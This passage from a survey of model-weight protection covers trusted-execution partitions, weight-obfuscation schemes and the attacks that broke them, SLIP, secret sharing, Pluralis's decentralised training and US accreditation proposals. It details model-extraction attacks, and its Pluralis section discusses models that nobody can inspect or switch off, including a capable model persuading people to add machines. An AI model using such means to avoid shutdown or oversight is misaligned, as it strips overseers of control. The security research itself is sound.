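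A cruder lock is a check that stops the model from running without the owner's permission. Cheng (2025) points out in *OML* that anyone who has the model can find such a check and remove it. Removal attacks defeated the Anti-SAT chip lock in the same way. Building the check into the network's arithmetic makes removal slower but not impossible. No lock or partition can stop an attacker from copying a model's behaviour through enough authorised queries.

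Cheng's fallback is to prove theft afterwards. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to secret questions, then puts those questions to any model suspected of being a copy. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B could hold 24,576 of these question-and-answer fingerprints with no measurable loss of quality. The method can't detect a stolen copy that is run in private, because the owner can't question it.

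### A small trusted machine and a fast untrusted one

Running a whole network inside a trusted execution environment can make it up to 50 times slower, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023). There may not be room for it either. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, give 16–64 megabytes as the typical size of the protected area on Arm devices, while one weight matrix in Llama-3-8B takes up 112. Designers therefore keep part of the network in the protected area and run the rest on a graphics processor (GPU). In one of the simplest designs, they protect only the last layer:

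1. The GPU runs all the earlier layers, with their weights in plain view.
2. It passes the resulting activations to the protected area.
3. The protected area applies the secret last layer and releases only the final answer, such as "cat".

The device's owner sees the exposed weights, the activations and the answer, but not the last layer's weights or the scores behind the answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such partitions work. They reviewed 15 designs published between 2018 and 2023, sorted the ten that fitted their threat model into five types, and attacked one design of each type. The targets were image classifiers made by fine-tuning public models on private data. The attacker knew the public model, had every exposed weight, and could use the target to label a number of images equal to less than 1% of its training set.

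The table gives the stolen copy's accuracy for one network, ResNet18, on a ten-category image test. The last column covers 12 combinations of network and image collection, and compares the stolen copy's accuracy with the accuracy the attacker achieved when the whole model was protected.

| Design | What the protected area holds | Accuracy of stolen copy | Average relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
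| No protection | Nothing | 95.9% | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 87.6% | 3.92 |
| Serdab | First four layers | 93.9% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 89.9% | 3.91 |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 92.6% | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear steps; other layers disguised | 91.6% | 4.28 |
| Whole model protected | Everything | 19.9% | 1.00 |

All five designs gave the attacker a copy almost as good as the original. They also leaked information about the private training data. When the whole model was protected, an attacker trying to tell whether a particular image had been in the training set was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Against the five designs, the attacker's average accuracy was about 58% to 70%.

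The public model explains much of this. Fine-tuning usually changes a network's weights only a little, so the public weights are a good first guess at the hidden ones. The attacker uses them to fill the gaps, copies in the exposed weights, and then needs only a little retraining to make the parts work together. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss chips, but a foundry guessing at a chip's hidden wires has a similar advantage. Design software tends to place connected gates close together, so the foundry can guess that nearby gates are connected.

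An owner could protect more layers, but it is hard to know how many are enough. When Zhang and colleagues protected AlexNet from the last layer backwards, they needed to run 39% of the computation in the protected area for two image collections and all of it for the other two. They found no way to predict the right amount without testing each network on each collection. The protected area also computes about 30 times more slowly than a GPU.

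Their experiments used small image networks. If a company trains a language model from scratch, an attacker has no public base model to borrow from, so reconstructing the missing parts should be harder. The attacker would then face the model completion problem that Martic and colleagues studied in 2018.

Zhang and colleagues blame the usual practice of training the network first and dividing it afterwards, because by then the private data has changed weights throughout the network. Their design, TEESlice, divides the network before training. A public model stays outside the protected area with its weights unchanged, and the owner trains small additional pieces that stay inside.

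With TEESlice, the stolen copy's accuracy fell to 31.4% in the ResNet18 test, and its average relative accuracy was 1.23. The victim model was as accurate as an undivided one, and the protected area did about a tenth of the computing that other partitions needed for similar security. TEESlice suits a company that adapts a public model but offers little to one that trained its entire model and wants to keep all of it secret.

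### Disguising the exposed weights

Other designs, including ShadowNet, disguise all the large weight matrices before giving them to the GPU. The protected area corrects the GPU's results and carries out the small non-linear steps.

Adding a matrix of random numbers, $R$, to the weights $W$ would disguise them securely. The GPU would multiply the activations $X$ by the disguised weights and return $XW + XR$, and the protected area would subtract $XR$. But calculating $XR$ takes as much work as calculating $XW$, so using the GPU would save no time. Designers therefore use disguises that take little computation to undo, such as reordering a matrix's columns or multiplying each column by a secret number.

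Disguises that take little compute leave patterns in the matrix they hide. Suppose a matrix has the columns (1, 2) and (3, 1). The owner swaps them, then triples the first and doubles the second, so the GPU receives (9, 3) and (2, 4). The proportions within each column are still 3 to 1 and 1 to 2, so if the public model has a column (1.1, 2), it almost certainly corresponds to (2, 4).

*Game of Arrows* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this weakness to attack five designs, according to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). Wang's team proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret column to each column. This changes the proportions, and the original attack then did little better than copying the model from its answers.

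Liu and colleagues broke the repair in August 2026. Because every column contains some multiple of the same secret column, an attacker can compare the columns to find what they have in common and remove it. Liu and colleagues matched at least 99.92% of the disguised columns to those of the public model. Without querying the victim models, they rebuilt classifiers that gave the same answer as the originals on 94–99.5% of test inputs.

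Increasing the number of secret columns used to hide a language model from 64 to 512 reduced the agreement from 96% to 48%. But 99.98% of the columns could still be matched, and each extra secret column requires more computation in the protected area.

ArrowCloak's designers argued that breaking it would be as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem that underlies much modern cryptography. To prove this, they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues found that the designers had only rewritten their scheme to look like the problem, which does not show that the scheme is hard to break. Several chip locks that their designers called provably secure also turned out to be breakable.

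In September 2026 Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the disguises in seven published designs are all special cases of one formula:

$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

$S$ changes a few individual weights, and $L$ adds multiples of a few secret columns. $D$ rescales the columns and $\Pi$ reorders them. None of these operations hides the columns' proportions well enough, so combining them does not help much. The researchers' attack produced good copies of models protected by such designs.

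They then proposed a stronger disguise that mixes the columns together and also changes the rows. On average, it reduced the copy's accuracy to what an attacker could achieve from the model's answers alone. But they tested it only against their existing attack, not one adapted to the new disguise, and the earlier repair had also seemed to work until somebody designed an attack for it. They do not claim that the new disguise is secure in general.

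An attack by Saini and colleagues does not need a public base model. Some designs also mask the activations they send to the GPU by adding random numbers, known as noise. The protected area has to calculate how the noise changes the GPU's result in order to correct for it. With fresh noise each time, Llama-3-8B took 187 seconds to produce its first word. Preparing ten sets in advance and mixing them in varying proportions cut this to 3.6 seconds.

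The shortcut is insecure because mixtures of ten sets of noise can vary in only ten independent ways, while the masked activations contain 14,336 numbers. After seeing enough examples, an attacker can recognise the noise and filter it out. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer in about six minutes, which suggests that all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. One layer of a model with 405 billion weights took 101 minutes. The rebuilt Llama model matched the original's score on a mathematics test and ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

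The attack ran on a simulation of a design called TransLinkGuard with prepared noise added, not on a commercial product. Preparing more noise slowed the attack but did not stop it.

Saini and colleagues also defeated an integrity check used in two designs, SOTER and TSQP. To catch a GPU that returns false results, the protected area mixes test inputs, whose answers it already knows, with the real inputs. It builds these tests from a small prepared set too, so an attacker can recognise them, process them correctly and return false results for the real inputs.

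### SLIP

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Microsoft researchers, proposed a way to split individual weight matrices between a trusted machine, such as the company's server, and an untrusted one, such as a customer's laptop.

The method relies on singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simpler matrices in order of size:

$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j u_j v_j^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq \sigma_r$$

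Each term is a column $u_j$ times a row $v_j^{\top}$, scaled by a number $\sigma_j$. The trusted machine keeps the first $k$ terms, $W_C$, and the untrusted machine receives the rest, $W_D$. In language models, the first few terms often matter far more than the others. They also require little computation. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, 50 terms take about 410,000 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the full matrix.

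For each split layer, the two machines work as follows:

1. Before any query arrives, the trusted machine draws a list of random numbers, $r$, and calculates $c = W_D r$.
2. When a query reaches the layer, the trusted machine adds $r$ to the layer's input $a$ and sends the sum to the untrusted machine.
3. The untrusted machine multiplies the sum by its part of the weights and returns $W_D(a + r)$.
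4. The trusted machine subtracts $c$, which leaves $W_D a$. It adds its own result, $W_C a$, and applies the layer's non-linear step.

For example, a single weight of 5 could be split into 4 for the trusted machine and 1 for the untrusted one. If the input is 2 and the random number is 6, the untrusted machine receives their sum, 8, and returns 1 × 8 = 8. The trusted machine subtracts 1 × 6, which leaves 2, and adds 4 × 2 to get 10, the same as 5 × 2. The real system does this arithmetic within a fixed range that wraps around, so the masked input is equally likely to be any number in the range and reveals nothing about the input.

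Refael and colleagues prove that these masked messages do not help the untrusted machine recover the secret weights. The proof depends on a "safe" split, in which the exposed weights give an attacker no real advantage over someone who can only query the model. They hypothesized that such a split exists and tested the hypothesis. Removing fewer than ten terms from certain layers raised the model's perplexity from about 10 into the thousands, ruining its predictions.

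They also attacked Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by fine-tuning its exposed part on a public dataset. The attack failed when 92–97.5% of the model was exposed, but exposing more made recovery easier. This was only one attack on one model. If the secret model were a fine-tuned version of a public one, its largest terms would probably be close to the public model's, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

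SLIP does not reduce the model's accuracy. In a simulation of a simplified Llama 2 with a third of its layers split, the untrusted machine took an estimated 150 milliseconds, data transfer took 71, and the trusted machine, which did 1.5% of the calculations, took less than 1.

That figure excludes the work of preparing masks. Calculating $c$ for a new mask takes the same multiplication by $W_D$ that the untrusted machine later performs. If every mask is used once, as the security proof requires, the trusted machine does as much work on the split layers as it hands over. Doing this work in advance shortens the wait but saves no computing. Reusing or mixing masks would save computing, but Saini and colleagues exploited that shortcut to attack other designs. They list SLIP among the systems that prepare masks in advance but did not attack it.

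Another gap in the 2024 procedure is that it masks data only between split layers. Wherever a split layer meets an unsplit one, the procedure sends unmasked activations to the untrusted machine. If a split layer sits between two unsplit ones, the untrusted machine receives both the split layer's input and its output. According to the paper, someone who has enough of these pairs may be able to calculate the secret weights.

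*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) closed this gap by splitting every layer, which also means preparing masks for every layer. Its proofs still assume that the split is safe. It also added a check against false results, in which the trusted machine combines the numbers in each answer using secret random multipliers and compares the total with a value that takes little computation to find. With 32 layers, a number range of about 2 billion and one check per layer, a false result would escape detection at most about once in 67 million attempts.

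### Secret sharing and multiparty computation

SLIP puts the most important part of each matrix on the trusted machine. Secret sharing, the basis of secure multiparty computation, splits every number at random instead.

Suppose the secret weight is 7, and all arithmetic uses the digits 0 to 9, wrapping around after 9. The owner draws a digit at random, say 3, and gives it to Alice. Bob gets 4, because 3 + 4 = 7. Alice learns nothing about the secret from her 3, because Bob's share could be any digit, and so could the secret. Bob learns nothing from his 4 for the same reason. If the owner had drawn 8, Bob would have received 9, because 8 + 9 = 17, which wraps around to 7.

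The owner has to split the number at random, because if the two parts were always roughly equal, Alice could guess from her 3 that the secret was about 6.

Alice and Bob can also calculate with their shares. To double the secret, each doubles their own share, giving 6 and 8. These add up to 14, which wraps around to 4, and doubling 7 also gives 14 and hence 4. Multiplying two shared numbers is harder:

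$$(x_A + x_B)(y_A + y_B) = x_A y_A + x_A y_B + x_B y_A + x_B y_B$$

Alice holds $x_A$ and $y_A$, and Bob holds $x_B$ and $y_B$. The two middle terms combine numbers from both people, so Alice and Bob have to exchange masked or encrypted messages to calculate them. A neural network needs a huge number of these products, and its non-linear steps need further exchanges.

Secret sharing hides the weights without needing a safe way to split the model, but it fails if the parties pool their shares. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Pencil*, 2024) note that two dishonest servers can break most such systems for training networks. Systems that stay secure unless every party colludes are slower.

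Pencil combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption and does not depend on parties refusing to collude. It trained simple networks to recognise handwritten digits within five hours and fine-tuned an image network with 23 million weights within eight hours. It protects the model from the companies that supply the training data, but the company that owns the model still holds all the weights, so Pencil does not create joint control.

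This overhead is a serious obstacle for large language models. In 2025, Cheng put the slowdown from homomorphic encryption at about 1,000 times. A model that normally produces 40 tokens a second would then need 25 seconds for each one. Cryptographic program obfuscation, which would hide a model inside a program that anyone could run, is further from practical use. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate that obfuscating a program that only computes the AND of 32 bits would take 23.5 minutes, and that the obfuscated program would fill 11.6 gigabytes and take 77 seconds to run once.

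Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024), in *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, report more manageable overhead. The model's owner keeps the first and last layers and sends the middle layers to outside servers as ordinary weights, not as the secret shares the name suggests. When the middle layers were split between two groups of servers, Llama 3.1 8B slowed from about 40 tokens a second to about one.

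In the experiment, three servers ran each group of layers so that the owner could check their results against each other, but the extra copies also made the model harder to keep secret. The researchers argue that one honest server is enough to protect the model. But if only one server is honest, two others hold the same layers and can pass them on. A dishonest group could then assemble everything except the owner's layers and try to retrain those.

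### Protected processors that hold the whole model

In data centres, newer hardware has removed much of the reason to divide a model. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs have a protected mode that can run an entire language model. It slows most queries by less than 7%, and the slowdown approaches zero for larger models and longer texts, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). The owner can send the weights encrypted and release the key only after attestation, in which the processor proves that it is genuine and running the agreed software.

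The owner's security still depends on the processor's maker being trustworthy, because a protected processor, like the Trusted Foundry, has access to the whole design. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) warns that some confidential GPUs leave their main memory unencrypted. Liu and colleagues write that mature protection of this kind is largely limited to recent Nvidia server hardware, so phones, laptops and older machines still need partitions.

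In 2025 researchers published physical attacks on trusted execution environments. These attacks particularly concern model owners because the people they distrust may have the machine, just as a foundry has the locked chip. Zhang's, Saini's and Zhou's teams all assumed in their tests that the protected area was secure. If someone can read it, TEESlice and every other partition that relies on it fails. SLIP would not be affected if its trusted half ran on the owner's server, but the customer's machine would then have to wait for a network reply at every split layer.

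## Training a model that no participant ever holds whole, 2024 to 2026

The methods in the previous section start with an owner who has the complete model and withholds part of it from others. Since 2024 the company Pluralis Research has been trying to do without such an owner. Its models start as random weights on many people's computers, and each computer trains only the layers it holds. In principle, nobody has a full copy during or after training.

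### Full copies and partial ones

Training described as "shared" or "distributed" often gives every participant the whole model. In data-parallel training, each participant trains a full copy of the weights on different data, and the participants periodically average their copies. If a weight is 4.2 in one copy and 4.6 in another, both participants continue from 4.4. Federated learning is data-parallel training for participants who want to keep their data private.

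insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* describes Chandler, a prototype that three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, built in 2025 using federated learning. Each laboratory trains the model on its own data, which it cannot easily share and which never leaves the laboratory. After each round, software averages the three sets of weights and sends the result back. Every laboratory therefore has the whole model, and a thief needs to get into only one of them to steal it. The laboratories accepted this risk and signed a memorandum of understanding on exchanging weights. They are still studying how to keep the model from memorising and repeating data.

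In data-parallel training, each new participant adds another machine from which someone could steal the whole model. In pipeline parallelism, a thief who breaks into one machine gets only one block of layers. Pluralis uses pipelines for security by placing the blocks on machines that belong to different people.

The drawback is that no participant can work alone for a while, as each can between averages in data-parallel training.

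### Protocol Learning

Pluralis's founder, Alexander Long, named this approach Protocol Learning in December 2024. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) gives mainly economic reasons for it. Only a few companies and governments can afford to train a leading model, and he argues that companies cannot keep giving such models away because they would never recover the cost.

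A large group could pool its computers instead, but Long doubts that volunteers would offer enough. The volunteer network Folding@home peaked in March 2020 at about 1.2 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second). Meta alone planned to buy processors capable of about 350 exaFLOPS by the end of 2024. Payment attracts far more hardware. Long estimates that Bitcoin miners used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times what Meta's processors would draw. However, miners can work almost independently, so the scale of Bitcoin mining is weak evidence that as much hardware could train one model together.

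Long would pay contributors with shares in the model, in the form of credentials proportional to the computing they supplied. Contributors could use these credentials to query the model or sell access to it. The model would stay on their machines and run there. The shares would lose their value if anyone could obtain all the weights, because that person could run the model more cheaply in one data centre and undercut everyone else. Long therefore requires that extracting a usable copy take any group more computing than training the model from scratch.

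Overproduction by a foundry poses a similar threat to a chip designer, although Long does not mention chips.

### Making old pieces useless

Dividing the model among machines does not meet that requirement on its own. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who keeps leaving and rejoining under new names. Each time, the protocol may assign the attacker a different block of layers, which the paper calls a stage, until the attacker has copied them all.

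Their defence is to keep changing the weights so that stages copied at different times do not fit together. Suppose the first stage ends by multiplying its activations $h$ by a matrix $V$, and the second begins by multiplying the result by a matrix $U$. The two stages agree on a random matrix $T$ that has an inverse. Multiplying by $T$ and then by $T^{-1}$ changes nothing, so they can insert both:

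$$hVU = hV(TT^{-1})U = h(VT)(T^{-1}U)$$

The first stage replaces $V$ with $VT$, the second replaces $U$ with $T^{-1}U$, and both are supposed to delete $T$. The model gives the same answers as before, but the weights on both sides of the boundary have changed.

For example, suppose the first stage sends the numbers (3, 4), and the second multiplies them by its weights (1, 2) and adds the results to get 3 + 8 = 11. A quarter-turn transform changes the numbers to (−4, 3) and the weights to (−2, 1), and the answer is still 8 + 3 = 11. A second quarter turn gives (−3, −4) and (−1, −2), which again make 11. An attacker who copied the first stage after one turn and the second stage after two would combine (−4, 3) with (−1, −2) and get 4 − 6 = −2 instead of 11.

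In general, if the attacker copies the first stage after transform 1 and the second stage after transform 3, the combination is

$$(VT_1)(T_3^{-1}T_2^{-1}T_1^{-1}U)$$

To make the two copies fit, the attacker has to insert the product $T_2T_3$ between them. Someone who held the second stage during transform 3 saw $T_3$ but not $T_2$. If the copies were only one transform apart, the attacker would know the missing matrix, so the protocol makes newcomers wait for two transforms before taking part.

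Real language models rescale the activations before each layer's main calculations and add the layer's input to its output. Both steps have to keep working after a transform, which requires some extra matrices. Long and colleagues mostly use random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the activations without changing their length. This keeps rounding errors from growing quickly.

### The odds of collecting a matching set

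Let $p$ be the attacker's share of all the machines in the pool, $S$ the number of stages, and $R$ the number of copies of each stage. The protocol assigns machines at random, so in any one step the attacker gets a given stage with a probability of about $pR$. Here a step is the time between two transforms. Without protection, the chance of having held every stage at some point during $T$ steps is about

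$$(pRT)^S$$

With $p$ = 0.001 (such as 10 machines out of 10,000), $R$ = 10, $S$ = 8 and $T$ = 100, the exact formula, $[1-(1-p)^{RT}]^S$, gives a chance of 2.6%, which passes 99.9% after 1,000 steps. The approximation $(pRT)^S$ works only when $pRT$ is small. Here $pRT$ is 1, so it wrongly gives certainty at 100 steps.

With the transforms, Long and colleagues calculate that the attacker needs all eight stages within three consecutive steps. The chance of getting one given stage in that time is about $3pR$ = 0.03. There are $T-2$ such periods, so the overall chance is about

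$$(T-2)(3pR)^S = 98 \times 0.03^8 \approx 6.4 \times 10^{-11}$$

That is about 6 in 100 billion. The protection depends heavily on the attacker's share, as the exact formulas show for 10 copies and eight stages:

| Attacker's share | Steps | Chance without transforms | Chance with transforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 2.6% | 6 in 100 billion |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 6 in 10 billion |
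| 1% | 100 | Over 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 115,200 | Over 99.9% | 91% |

The last row corresponds to 40 days with a transform every 30 seconds. The paper proposes rules that would lower these chances, such as keeping each machine in the stage it first receives and prioritizing machines that have waited longest.

However, the paper's odds are based on a fresh draw at every step, and they do not cover an attack that is possible when machines stay in one stage for a long time. The protocol tells participants to delete each transform, but a dishonest one can save them all. Suppose an attacker has a machine in stage 1 until noon, another in stage 2 from 11 until 3, and another in stage 3 from 2 onwards. The attacker can copy stages 1 and 2 while the first two machines overlap, then use the second machine's saved transforms to adjust the copy of stage 2 to fit stage 3. By repeating this, the attacker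 could assemble a finished model without ever holding all its stages at about the same time.

### What the tests found

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms to two small language models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. At 32-bit precision, the models' perplexity changed by less than 0.01. At 16-bit precision, rounding errors built up until the models became unusable. The researchers solved this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights on disk, transforming that copy and reloading the GPU from it. With a transform every 30 seconds, Llama ran about 3% more slowly, sent 0.1% more data and used about 10% more GPU memory.

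They also trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, on 1.9 billion tokens. Applying a transform every 100 steps added 1.6% to the training time. When the transforms used orthogonal matrices, the final loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss from ordinary training. Transforms that stretched the activations too unevenly spoiled the training.

This works only with some optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into changes to the weights. The researchers used one called Muon. The widely used AdamW doesn't work because it keeps a running average of squared gradients. Squaring removes the plus and minus signs, so there is no way to convert the average after a transform.

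To test an attack, the researchers joined layers of Llama from different points in training. The resulting model had a perplexity above 60,000, no better than a network with random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least about 60% of the computing needed to train a new model to that level, and reaching 17 took about 80%. In DeepMind's 2018 experiments, replacing a missing layer had typically taken 33–71% of the original training, whereas in this test the attacker had every layer but none of them matched.

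One reason to think a real attacker might do better is that the researchers treated each layer as a separate stage, which made every boundary between layers a mismatch. A real run has fewer stages and therefore fewer mismatches to repair. The paper notes that with only a few mismatches, the best learning rate was closer to that of ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests the pieces were still useful.

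Second, Long and colleagues retrained the network's weights in general. An attacker could instead keep the stolen weights fixed and search only for the missing matrix at each boundary, which they do not report trying. For Llama 3.2 1B, each of these matrices has about 4.2 million numbers, compared with over a billion in the whole model.

They do consider a way to calculate the missing matrix directly. If an attacker sees the activations $X$ that an input produces at one time and the activations $X'$ that the same input produces later, then

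$$X' = X\hat{T}$$

where $\hat{T}$ is the missing matrix. With enough varied activations, the attacker can solve for it. Long and colleagues think this is impractical because the protocol sends data to different machines at random, so the same input is very unlikely to reach the attacker twice. An attacker who also controlled an earlier stage could send the same false activations both times, but other copies of that stage would produce different ones, and a comparison would expose the fraud.

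The attacker may not need identical inputs, though. A rotation preserves the overall shape of a large collection of activations, such as how widely they spread in their main directions. An attacker might compare these shapes at two different times to work out how the activations had rotated. The researchers described in the previous section broke disguised weight matrices by looking for patterns that the disguise had preserved. The paper does not test whether a similar attack would work here.

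All the experiments ran on single machines that simulated a network, with models of at most about 1.5 billion weights. The security argument depends on most participants being honest. Every author works for Pluralis, which has a commercial interest in the method. Weiss (2025) reported on the company's funding in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*.

### Training over the internet

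Pluralis has shown that strangers can train a divided model together, but its public runs have not kept the model from Pluralis itself.

The first run, Node0, took place in September 2025. According to Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, over 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world helped train a model with 7.5 billion weights. The main obstacle was bandwidth. The activations for a single text sequence were 67 megabytes at each boundary, which would have taken about five seconds to send over a 100-megabit connection. Pluralis designed the network so that its activations varied in only a few directions, which let machines send a hundredth of the data and still reconstruct the activations exactly. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* puts the run at 36.6 billion tokens, which is very little for a model of that size.

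*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the next, much longer run, in which 330 outside machines helped train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026. The team divided the model's 32 layers into seven stages. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but training continued throughout. For the same theoretical computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional cluster of Nvidia H100 processors. The model's training loss was slightly higher than that of a comparable run on a cluster.

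Pluralis had the full weights, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever did. It alone ran the first and last stages, which held 12 of the 32 layers. It also kept four machines in each of the five middle stages and regularly saved every stage's weights to cloud storage. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised and needed Pluralis's machines.

An outside contributor could never hold the first or last stage but might have collected the five in the middle. Of the 208 outside clients that Pluralis admitted, 106 later rejoined. If Pluralis had assigned a random middle stage on each visit, a contributor would have needed about 11 visits on average to see all five, and would then have had to train replacements for the 12 missing layers.

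The run apparently did not use the transforms that would have made those pieces incompatible. Its optimizer was AdamW, which the transforms do not support, and Pluralis does not list them among the research behind Agora. The network was also much smaller than the transforms assume. Only about 105 machines held weights at any time, so an attacker with two or three machines would have controlled more than 1% of the total.

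Using the transforms in such a run may need further work. Pluralis has since found that models trained with Muon also develop the structure that its compression exploits, which removes one obstacle. But the compression relies on directions that all the stages know in advance, and the transforms keep changing the directions at each boundary.

Dividing the model does not protect its integrity, because any participant can send false results. Pluralis checked that contributors were running unmodified software, though Snewin calls this check weak in the case of Node0. During the 2026 run, only Pluralis's own machines averaged the weights across copies of each stage. A central service decided who could join and assigned each machine to a stage. Long wrote in 2024 that no effective method existed for proving that a participant had done its share of a large training run correctly. He suggested requiring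 a deposit that the participant would lose if a spot check found false work.

In September 2026 Pluralis tested a newer version of the system on Pluralis-13B, a 13-billion-weight model, using 62.4 billion tokens. In the earlier system, coordinating computers called trainers passed all the activations from stage to stage. The trainers held no weights, but they handled every stage's inputs and outputs, which would help anyone trying to imitate a stage. In the new version, the machines send activations directly to each other.

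### Parts that must stay in contact

The two parts of a split chip are joined only once. Training Pluralis-8B took about 1.5 billion transfers, because each of about 123 million text sequences had to cross six boundaries and return. None of the Pluralis papers makes this comparison.

Constant contact between the participants who hold a model's stages is slow and gives attackers activations to study, whereas a front-end foundry receives nothing back from the second plant. But contact also gives participants lasting control, because they can withdraw their stage at any time. A foundry has no say in how anyone uses the chips once it has delivered its wafers.

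Split manufacturing has no equivalent to the changing weights. A chip's design stays fixed, so a front-end foundry can keep its layout and spend years trying to work out the missing wires. With the transforms, an attacker's copy of one stage stops working with the others within a minute or so. Anyone who buys a split chip can also reverse engineer it, while a customer of a Pluralis-style model would receive only answers.

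### Inspecting and stopping the model

Long and colleagues warn that because their method keeps the weights from everyone, no one can inspect or disable them, which rules out some safety evaluations and content controls. The method could also help people run harmful AI services without fear of a takedown or forensic investigation. The researchers suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model together, enforce rules on its use and continuously publish measurements of its behaviour.

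Anyone with access could still question the model and study its answers. Each participant could also examine the activations in their own stage, although any tool for reading them would need adjusting after every transform. But investigators could not obtain a complete copy to search for hidden behaviour or to repeat a test on identical weights.

Long had already named the difficulty of stopping such a model the "No-Off Problem" in 2024, and he considers it the main risk of Protocol Learning. A few people can stop a model in a company's data centre by cutting the power, but a model spread across many people's machines keeps running as long as enough of those machines stay online. Participants earn money from the model, which gives them a reason to stay and others a reason to join. A very capable model might also persuade people to contribute more machines.

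A pipeline stops when every copy of any one stage goes offline, so he overstates the problem when he writes that all participants would have to withdraw at about the same time. In Pluralis-8B, a middle stage had about 16 copies, so the owners of those machines could have halted the model. If nobody had a backup, the stage's weights would have been lost permanently. More copies would make the model harder to stop but also give an attacker more chances to steal a stage.

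Long sees another way to intervene during training. If the protocol only spot-checks contributions, outsiders could ruin the model by repeatedly joining and sending false results, though they would lose their deposit each time. Checks that take little compute and are nearly perfect would protect honest training, but they would also remove this way to stop training in an emergency. The only option left might then be to physically disrupt the communications network. False contributions would also do little against a finished model, because its weights no longer change.

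Long still believes Protocol Learning would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. The training data and methods would be public, and smaller countries could help build and govern a model instead of depending on foreign companies. Pooling resources would give rivals less reason to race. Nobody could download the weights and remove the safeguards, as people can with open-weight models.

The last of these is Long's best argument because, if the method works, it follows directly from keeping the weights out of reach. Publishing the training data helps less, since a developer can know all of a model's training data and still not know what the model learned. The claim about racing is doubtful because Long expects these networks to train models far larger than any company can, and companies might respond by building faster.

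The warning has drawn little outside discussion. Buteau observes in *Pluralis is a bet that AI needs a protocol, not another lab* that any system of governance would have to work even though nobody fully possesses the model. Ben Goertzel does not answer Pluralis's warning directly in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, but he proposes a related design that would build in a form of human control. He has a stake in the question too, because he works on decentralised AI at SingularityNET.

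In Goertzel's design, most of the system runs normally, and secret sharing protects only the part that chooses the next step of reasoning. Routine tasks would need agreement from few or no machines, while the most dangerous would need agreement from a large group, plus human review. If too few machines agreed, the system could not carry out the task. Goertzel admits that someone could still imitate the protected part by watching its outputs for long enough, and that a group authorized to use it could ask for something harmful.

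## Cleared developers and compartmented AI projects, 2024 to 2026

Pluralis set out to train a model that nobody would own in full. Most policy writers would instead let one organisation hold the complete model and have the US government check that the organisation can be trusted. This approach is accreditation, the principle behind the Trusted Foundry, whereas partition, as in split manufacturing, avoids having a single holder. Between 2024 and 2026, several writers proposed authorising AI developers or bringing them into a secure national project, but none of the main proposals would give each contractor only part of the model.

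These writers compare AI development with the Manhattan Project, chemical plants and trading firms. None appears to compare it with trusted foundries or split manufacturing, and no other published source is known to do so.

### Authorising developers for federal use

The closest proposal to a Trusted Foundry for AI is SecureAI. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) set it out as one of four options in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for the research organisation RAND. They studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and the AI industry.

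Under SecureAI, federal agencies could use a company's models only if the company had protected them properly during development. The government already approves cloud services through a programme called FedRAMP, and a new branch of it would authorise AI developers:

1. Officials choose a low, moderate or high level of security, depending on how agencies will use the model and how sensitive their data is.
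2. The developer hires an accredited outside assessor to test its security.
3. The developer submits a security plan, and officials decide whether to authorise it.
4. The authorisation lasts for a set period, such as two years. During that time the developer must report incidents, undergo audits and have major changes to the model reassessed.

Officials could suspend or revoke the authorisation of a company that failed to fix problems. The three levels are based on a five-step scale from earlier RAND work. Step 1 should stop amateur hackers, and step 5 the most capable spy agencies. A model that handles personnel records would need steps 1 to 3, while one handling Secret or Top Secret data would need step 5.

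SecureAI would close a gap in the present rules. Mitch and colleagues note that agencies can already use models from OpenAI and Anthropic through approved clouds, without the companies applying the full set of controls to the systems where they develop them. The equivalent for a chip would be clearing the company that delivers it but not the foundry that makes it.

Another option, SAFE-AI, would need an act of Congress and would make security compulsory, with the strictest rules for models that take more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train. Fines for the worst failures would start at $10 million. The remaining options are an industry body that certifies its own members, and voluntary cooperation with the government. Mitch and colleagues expect SAFE-AI to achieve the most security and voluntary cooperation to achieve the least. Under all four options, each developer keeps its whole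 model.

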